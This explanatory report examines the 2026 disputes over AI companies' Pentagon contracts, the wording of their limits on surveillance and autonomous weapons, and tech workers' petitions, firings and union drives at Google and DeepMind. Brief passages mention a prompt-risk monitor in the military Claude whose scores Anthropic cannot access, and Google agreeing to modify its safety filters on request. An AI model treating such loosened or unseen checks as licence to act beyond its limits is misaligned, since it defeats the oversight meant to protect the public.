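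OpenAI employees publicly questioned the company's Pentagon deal, and some customers switched from ChatGPT to Claude, according to The Decoder's *After leaks and massive criticism OpenAI adds safeguard clauses to Pentagon contract*. Altman apologised and promised to renegotiate. On 2 March OpenAI published an added clause against deliberate surveillance of Americans, but the two sides had not yet formally signed it, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, acknowledged that the first version had "left legitimate questions unanswered", as TechRadar's *The biggest losers in all of this are everyday people* reported. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's hardware and robotics work, resigned over the deal.

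Of the texts in the 2026 dispute, OpenAI's contract is the best evidence that criticism can change a company's terms, because OpenAI added the new clause three days after the deal. But OpenAI was also losing customers at the time, so the change cannot be attributed to staff alone.

Anthropic sued on 9 March in two courts, because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. More than 30 OpenAI and Google employees, including Dean, filed a brief supporting Anthropic and warned that punishing it would harm American competitiveness in AI. In August the California court ruled that the designation before it was unlawful and that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism. In September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic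 asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the second designation stands unless that court rules otherwise. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it.

In April, Google accepted the Pentagon's clause in a contract that allows "any lawful purpose" on classified networks. The contract also states that Google's technology "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that close to 600 employees signed a letter against the deal when news of it leaked, and that the total later reached about 1,000. Alex Turner, a DeepMind researcher who had spent two months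 trying to prevent the deal, said that Google could not veto uses and had agreed to modify its safety filters at the government's request. By April, Google could cite competitors that had accepted the clause and the punishment of the one that had refused.

### Who drew Anthropic's red lines

The evidence suggests that Anthropic's limits came from its leaders rather than from staff pressure. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the company's usage policy for the Pentagon had always contained both restrictions, so they predated the letters of February 2026. Amodei argued for the restrictions in emails to Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who led the talks. Anthropic told the court that giving them up would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". The people who campaigned publicly worked for other companies, and no petition from Anthropic's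 own staff is known to have preceded the limits.

This evidence is incomplete because court papers about talks with the government would not show arguments inside the company. Anthropic also recruits people who worry about AI, and its leaders may have expected some of them to leave if it gave in. Staff may therefore have made it harder for Amodei to back down, even if they did not set the company's limits.

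### What the different wordings would do

A US defence agency could buy the location and browsing records of millions of Americans from data brokers, then use an AI model to assemble a profile of each person. Amodei gave much the same example. The agency would need no warrant to buy the records, and legal experts told Nolan that current law also lets it analyse them with AI.

| Wording | Does it forbid the profiling? | What the company could do |
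|---|---|---|
| A red line against mass domestic surveillance (Anthropic) | Yes, even though the law allows it. | Object that the agency had broken the contract, if the company found out. |
| "Any lawful use", with no other limit | No, because both the purchase and the analysis are legal. | Nothing under the contract. |
| "Should not be used for" (Google) | Not in any enforceable way. The phrase expresses an expectation. | Complain, but not veto the use. |
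| The clause OpenAI added in March | Yes, if the surveillance is deliberate. It covers purchased data explicitly. | End the contract for breach. |

OpenAI's first version might have allowed the profiling. It barred "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' "private information", and an agency could argue that records anyone can buy are not private. The added clause is much better on this point, but it applies only to intentional surveillance. An agency that bought data to look for foreigners, and collected millions of Americans' records with it, could deny that it meant to monitor the Americans. Anthropic's wording leaves open how many people an agency must watch before the surveillance counts as "mass".

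Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, told Nolan that OpenAI's contract seemed to give some guarantee against domestic surveillance and that Google's gave none. Bullock added that less of OpenAI's contract was public than of Google's, and that the parts OpenAI had not published might weaken the guarantee.

### Wording and conduct

A supplier may be unable to check whether a customer keeps the promises in its contract. Anthropic cannot directly see how the Pentagon uses Claude or enforce its limits by technical means. The military version contains a monitor that scores prompts for risk, but the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic has no access to the scores. OpenAI says it can verify compliance because it runs its own safety filters and involves staff with security clearances, but outsiders cannot check this claim.

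A published document may also not apply to the product the military uses. Anthropic trains its general Claude models on a "constitution" that encourages them to refuse some harmful requests. Abiri (2026) points out in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* that the company told reporters it would not necessarily train military models on the same document.

Comparing texts can also make a narrow limit look broader than it is. According to Abiri, the US military used Claude inside Palantir's Maven system to help identify targets in Iran, even after Trump had banned it. This did not necessarily cross either red line. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reported the military's statement that humans made the final decisions. So the company with the firmest limits in 2026 was supplying the successor to the project that Google's staff had protested against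 in 2018. The workers' most widely signed demand had also narrowed, from opposing all warfare technology in the Maven letter to opposing two uses of AI in "We Will Not Be Divided".

Google signed the Nimbus contract while its 2018 pledge was in force, so the pledge did not keep it out of work that many employees thought harmful. The company deleted the pledge in 2025, but that does not prove it began building weapons.

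### Should companies or governments decide?

Joel Thayer, a lawyer at the America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a pro-Trump think tank, argues that those "most accountable to the American people" should set the terms of war. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, he accepts that a company may decline the government's business, but argues that it may not become embedded in military systems and keep "a private veto over lawful operations". The argument applies at least as strongly to employees, who do not run the company.

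One reply to Thayer is that a supplier who states its limits before signing isn't giving anyone orders. The Pentagon can buy from someone else, and it did. Amodei agreed that military decisions belong to the Pentagon and offered to help it change suppliers. This reply is weaker once the armed forces depend on a product, as they seem to have depended on Claude in Iran. But the Iran case also suggests that Anthropic had no veto in practice. Thayer's objection is strong against a supplier that could cut off service in the middle of an operation, but much weaker against limits that were in the contract from the start.

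It also matters which part of the government decides. Congress has not legislated on the Pentagon's use of AI models, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*. An "any lawful use" clause therefore leaves many choices to the executive, under laws that predate the technology. Abiri thinks the use of AI to identify bombing targets should not depend on "the moral fortitude of a single CEO" and wants legislatures and treaties to settle it. That is a good argument for passing laws, but it gives companies little reason to drop their limits in the meantime.

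Morning Consult polled 1,976 US adults on 25 February 2026 for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank. In ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026), 53 percent said AI companies should be allowed to restrict uses such as domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, while 29 percent said companies should have to give the military full access. Support for company limits was 58 percent among Democrats and 43 percent among Republicans.

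These answers may reflect dislike of the two uses more than a considered view about who should decide. In the same poll, 79 percent wanted a human to make the final decision before any use of lethal force, and 56 percent had heard little or nothing about the Anthropic dispute. The published results cover the rights of companies, not of employees who disagree with their company's decision.

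## What firings, union drives and surveys show about workers' leverage

Google employees helped end one Pentagon contract in 2018 but failed to prevent another in 2026. *Activism by the AI Community*, by the Cambridge researcher Haydn Belfield, attributes the early successes to AI workers' shared culture and scarcity. They went to the same conferences and published in the same places, which made it easier to agree on what to oppose, and managers had to listen to workers they could not easily replace. Demis Hassabis made a similar point in 2019, when he advised researchers to "vote with their feet". His staff at DeepMind are now seeking union recognition.

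Belfield took his definition of bargaining power from the labour scholars Dau-Schmidt and Ellis, who say that workers have power if they can impose costs on an employer that refuses to agree, and can bear their own costs in the meantime. He also used their five factors that determine how much power workers have, and judged that four of them favoured AI workers.

| Factor | Belfield's judgement in 2020 | Evidence since |
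|---|---|---|
| What the company sells | Favours workers. Online services need constant upkeep, and companies that sell to the public fear bad publicity. | Both points still hold. OpenAI lost some ChatGPT customers over its Pentagon deal. |
| How bargaining is organised | Favours employers. Few workers have a union, and many have signed non-disclosure agreements. | Little has changed in the US. DeepMind staff in London are trying to change it there. |
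| How the work is done | Favours workers, because it takes rare skills. | AI now does part of the work, and DeepMind organisers fear that companies will soon call researchers replaceable. |
| The wider economy | Favours workers, because demand for them exceeds supply. | Layoffs have weakened most engineers. Leading researchers are still scarce. |
| Commitment to collective action | Fairly strong. | A much smaller share of Google's staff signs letters against military work. |

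The job market has changed a great deal since 2020, though not for everyone. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026), a newsletter article sympathetic to the union, says DeepMind has had no layoffs in years and worries about losing researchers. Elsewhere at Google, the layoff petition of July 2026 showed how insecure many workers felt, even though Alphabet had just taken in $109.9 billion in a quarter (TechSpot, *Over 4,500 Google workers demand layoff protections*). Belfield's argument from scarcity probably still holds for a few thousand researchers at the leading labs, but it is much weaker for the engineers who made up most of the early movement.

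None of the five factors covers rival suppliers, an omission that matters most for 2026. In an appendix, Belfield wrote that the government, company managers and employees all had to agree before AI companies would take up military work. That is true only if no other company can do the job, but by May 2026 the Pentagon had agreements to use AI from Google and six other companies on classified networks, according to Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026).

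Companies had wanted defence work for some time. In *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security Through Collaborative Contracts*, Bowne (2023) surveyed business decision-makers at AI firms and then interviewed some of them. The firms found the Pentagon an attractive customer, and Bowne concluded that contract law and purchasing procedures were among the biggest obstacles to working with it. The study covers people who decide on sales, so it doesn't show what the firms' engineers thought. Firms that dislike defence work may also have been less willing to take part.

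### How many people signed

The share of Google's workforce that signs letters against military and immigration contracts has fallen sharply. Alphabet grew from about 85,000 employees in spring 2018 to about 190,000 at the end of 2025.

| Petition at Google | Signers | Share of Alphabet's employees |
|---|---|---|
| Project Maven, 2018 | About 4,000 | 4.7% |
| ICE and CBP, February 2026 | More than 800 | 0.4% |
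| Classified Pentagon contract, April 2026 | More than 600 at first, by the count in Fortune (2026), and later about 1,000 | 0.3%, later 0.5% |
| Layoffs, July 2026 | More than 4,500 | 2.4% |

These percentages are approximate because Alphabet's headcount includes businesses other than Google and leaves out contractors, some of whom may have signed. But the share that opposed the Pentagon contract was about a ninth of the share that opposed Maven, and no plausible correction would close a gap that large.

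Google employees still sign petitions in large numbers. The layoff petition drew more than four times as many signers as the Pentagon letter did three months earlier. Employees may care more about their jobs than about Google's work for the Pentagon. Or they may think it is safer to ask for job security than to oppose a military contract, and Google's record of dismissals gives them some reason to think so.

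### What happened to the organisers

The Google Walkout of 1 November 2018 followed a New York Times report that Google had paid a departing executive $90 million after finding an accusation of sexual misconduct against him credible. The 20,000 people who walked out, including contractors, equalled about a fifth of Alphabet's staff. They wanted a workers' representative on the board and an end to forced arbitration, which sends employees' complaints to a private hearing instead of a court. Google dropped forced arbitration for sexual harassment claims within days and for all disputes with its own employees in early 2019, but it did not give workers a seat on the board.

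In April 2019 two of the organisers, Meredith Whittaker and Claire Stapleton, told colleagues that Google had retaliated against them. Stapleton said a manager had told her she would be demoted, and Whittaker said she would have to give up her work on AI ethics. Google denied retaliating. Both women had left the company by the end of the summer.

That August, more than 1,000 Google employees signed a petition asking the company not to work for CBP or ICE. On 25 November, three days before Thanksgiving, Google fired Laurence Berland, Paul Duke, Rebecca Rivers and Sophie Waldman, who became known as the Thanksgiving Four. Rivers had helped organise the petition. Google said the four had broken its data security rules by searching for colleagues' documents and calendars. They said Google was punishing them for organising.

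In December 2020, the general counsel of the National Labor Relations Board, who acts as its prosecutor, accused Google of illegally firing Berland and a fifth worker, Kathryn Spiers, but did not take up the cases of Duke, Rivers and Waldman. In 2021, after a change of president, a new acting general counsel added those three to the complaint. Google settled with Berland that July, and the board never ruled on whether the protest over CBP was protected.

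The largest round of dismissals followed the sit-ins over Nimbus on 16 April 2024, when protesters occupied Google offices in New York and Sunnyvale, California. Police arrested nine people. Google fired 28 employees the next day and more the following week, about 50 in all by the organisers' count. The organisers said some of those fired had only watched, but Google replied that it had confirmed each one took part in disruption. The fired workers complained to the labour board, but no ruling is known.

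These cases show that Google was willing to lose dozens of employees at once, which would have been unlikely if it found them all as hard to replace as Belfield's theory suggests. Google may not have become harsher towards the same behaviour, because occupying an executive's office is more disruptive than signing a letter.

Sum and colleagues interviewed organisers at 28 American workplaces, for about 90 minutes each, and their accounts give some idea of how dismissals affect the people who remain. One said a round of layoffs made everybody afraid of being laid off next. Another described a company that shut down its internal Slack messaging for several weeks after it discovered union activity, so organisers could not tell who still worked there. At a third workplace, a union dissolved after the company offered every employee money to leave.

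The researchers found volunteers to interview through social media, a conference and the Tech Workers Coalition. Three of the four researchers had been active in union campaigns themselves. The study is therefore good evidence of what organisers experience, but it can't show how common those experiences are or why other workers didn't take part.

### What American law protects

The National Labor Relations Act protects employees who act together for "mutual aid or protection", whether or not they have a union. In Eastex v. NLRB (1978), the Supreme Court held that this protection covers some political causes outside the workplace, but that a cause can be too remote from the workers' interests as employees to be covered.

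This makes legal protection for complaints about end use uncertain. If several engineers ask for a promise that nobody will be disciplined for declining military projects, the law probably protects them because they are asking about their own working conditions. If they ask Google to stop selling cloud services to CBP because of how the agency treats migrants, Google can answer that the complaint concerns other people. The labour board accepted a similar answer in Waters of Orchard Park (2004), where it found that nurses who reported excessive heat in a nursing home to a state hotline had no protection because they were concerned about their patients rather than their own conditions.

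Engineers could reply that what they are made to build is itself a condition of their work. Whether that argument succeeds can depend heavily on who is in office, as the disagreement between two general counsels over the Thanksgiving Four shows.

Legal protection also depends on the form of protest. The Supreme Court ruled in NLRB v. Fansteel (1939) that an employer could dismiss workers who had seized its building in a sit-down strike. The people who occupied Google offices in 2024 therefore had a weak case even if the law protected their message, though any bystanders Google fired would have a stronger one.

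Winning a case may not help workers much either. One person interviewed by Sum and colleagues thought the board's penalty against their company was trivial next to its income. Cases can also take a long time, because an employer can refuse to bargain and contest the union's certification, as Google did with the contractors at Accenture, according to the NLRB's *Accenture d/b/a Accenture Flex and Google, LLC* (2026).

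### The union drive at DeepMind

DeepMind is a good test of Belfield's theory because it has the kind of workforce he had in mind. In May 2024, roughly 5 percent of its staff signed a letter asking its leaders to investigate whether armed forces were using DeepMind's technology, cut off any that were, and set up a body to prevent military use in future. In response, managers pointed to Google's AI Principles, which still ruled out weapons.

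Google deleted that rule nine months later, which started the union drive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Ask UK Arbitration Body to Trigger Union Ballot* (2026), which summarises reporting by WIRED. One employee recalled that when they joined, "we really made a big deal about the principles, the red lines". The Financial Times reported that by April 2025 about 300 London staff were seeking to join the Communication Workers Union (CWU).

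In May 2026 members of the Communication Workers Union (CWU) at DeepMind voted by 98 percent to seek recognition, which would oblige the company to bargain with the union. Only union members took part, so the vote doesn't show what DeepMind's staff as a whole want. The company refused on 19 May but agreed to talks through Acas, the state conciliation service. The CWU's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026) lists an independent ethics body and a right to refuse projects on moral grounds among the workers' demands. They also want the old pledge restored and an end to the American and Israeli militaries' use of Google's AI. In ZNetwork's *AI Workers Against the War Machine*, a DeepMind employee added the more traditional demand of assurances about redundancies caused by automation.

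Sofia Liguori had been part of the union effort before she resigned in October. In a letter to colleagues, which Biddle quotes, she urged them to "stay human". She also made public her employment agreement, which barred her from criticising DeepMind for life. In November, DeepMind researchers asked to be released from confidentiality terms so they could discuss AI's risks publicly, according to The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks*. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) also reported growing frustration among the London staff.

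Such terms weaken the threat to resign. When researchers can explain why they left, the company may lose customers and recruits as well as an employee. Liguori's publicity seems to have had an effect, since Steinhorn reports that DeepMind is looking to amend the lifelong clause, including in existing contracts. If it does, one resignation will have changed the rules on speech, but not the military contracts that prompted it.

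The talks failed, and on 12 November the Communication Workers Union (CWU) and another union, Unite, applied to the Central Arbitration Committee (CAC), the public body that can order a British employer to recognise a union. Reports disagree about how many people the unions would represent. Bot Mutiny gives about 1,000, Steinhorn gives 1,200, and the CWU says "over 1,000". The number is not yet final. The CAC first decides whether an application can go ahead, and only then settles which workers it covers if the two sides cannot agree, according to its *2025/26 Annual Report* (2026).

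Steinhorn wrote on 1 December of an "upcoming union election", but there is no known order for a ballot. The unions had asked the committee to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot, and the organisers expected it in the coming months.

They could still lose. The CWU applied in May 2025 to represent staff at an Apple shop in Cambridge, and in June 2026 the Central Arbitration Committee declared that the union was not entitled to recognition (*Recognition Decision*, 2026). Other changes in British law have made recruiting easier. Google agreed in November to let a different union, Prospect, recruit in its UK offices after unions gained a right to enter workplaces (Stan, *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters*, 2026).

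### What recognition would cover

Even if a union won recognition through the CAC, Google would not have to negotiate about its work with the Pentagon. Recognition gives a union the right to bargain over pay, hours and holidays, as the government's *Statutory recognition guidance on Part I of Schedule A1* sets out. DeepMind's managers have made the same point to the organisers. The company could still agree to discuss ethics, and might do so to keep its researchers.

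A strike over military contracts would also be risky, because British law generally shields a union from being sued over a strike only in a trade dispute, which must be mainly about employment matters such as terms and conditions. In BBC v Hearn (1977), broadcasting staff threatened to stop the transmission of a football final to South Africa in protest against apartheid. The Court of Appeal held that this was not a trade dispute. Lord Denning, one of the judges, suggested that it could have become one if the staff had first asked for a contract term excusing them from such broadcasts. DeepMind's workers could use this approach by demanding a right to refuse military projects.

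British and American law therefore both favour a demand to opt out over a demand to cancel a contract. Opting out would affect the customer only if enough people did it to stop the work, which is at least conceivable at DeepMind. Liguori told Steinhorn that AI systems need continuous maintenance and that the companies "cannot afford strikes", though she added that no strike was close.

### How many workers object

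Petitions and strikes need workers who object. Aiken, Kagan and Page (2020) tried to find out how many there were after the Maven dispute in *“Cool Projects” or “Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?”*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They emailed about 4,000 AI professionals at American companies in spring 2020 and received 160 replies. About 38 percent of respondents felt positive about working on AI projects funded by the Pentagon, nearly 40 percent were neutral, and fewer than a quarter were negative.

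The study also included an experiment in which each person read about one of several imaginary Pentagon contracts and said whether they would work on it. Of those who read about predicting extreme weather for disaster relief in the United States, 86 percent were willing. Of those who read about augmented-reality headsets for American soldiers, a project much like the one Microsoft's workers had opposed in 2019, only 42 percent were. The groups were very small, at 21 and 19 people, but the gap is large enough to suggest that workers cared more about the particular use than about the customer.

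Only 4 percent of the people contacted replied, and the researchers could not tell whether the rest thought differently. The survey also predates ChatGPT and the wars in Gaza and Iran. It is useful mainly as evidence against the idea that AI workers in the Maven years were united against the military.

*Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (Abdalla, Abdalla and colleagues, 2026), a newer survey of people about to enter the industry, covered 129 computing students and recent graduates in Canada and the United States, of whom 90 were in their final year or had just finished. Among those 90, 48 percent were not concerned about their labour serving military purposes, and 30 percent were. Respondents ranked pay first and ethics last among six job considerations, although nearly all had been taught some ethics.

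Some respondents had applied to companies involved in things they objected to, such as military work or invasions of privacy. The survey then gave them examples of this involvement and asked for their reaction. Only 55 percent said they were now less likely to apply. Many blamed the job market or said that somebody else would take the job. One wrote that a company's cloud services for the military "would not be sufficient to stop me from applying".

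The sample is small, and the researchers warn that it does not represent computing students in general. People who answer unpaid surveys also tend to be more socially engaged than average, so the true level of concern may be lower.

Respondents also underestimated how many others shared their concern about military work. On average, they guessed that 17 percent of people in their field were concerned, while 30 percent of respondents expressed concern themselves. If the same is true inside companies, some employees stay silent because they wrongly believe they are almost alone. A petition that shows how many people have signed can correct that belief, but it is hard to circulate when an employer has closed the internal channels where colleagues would see it.
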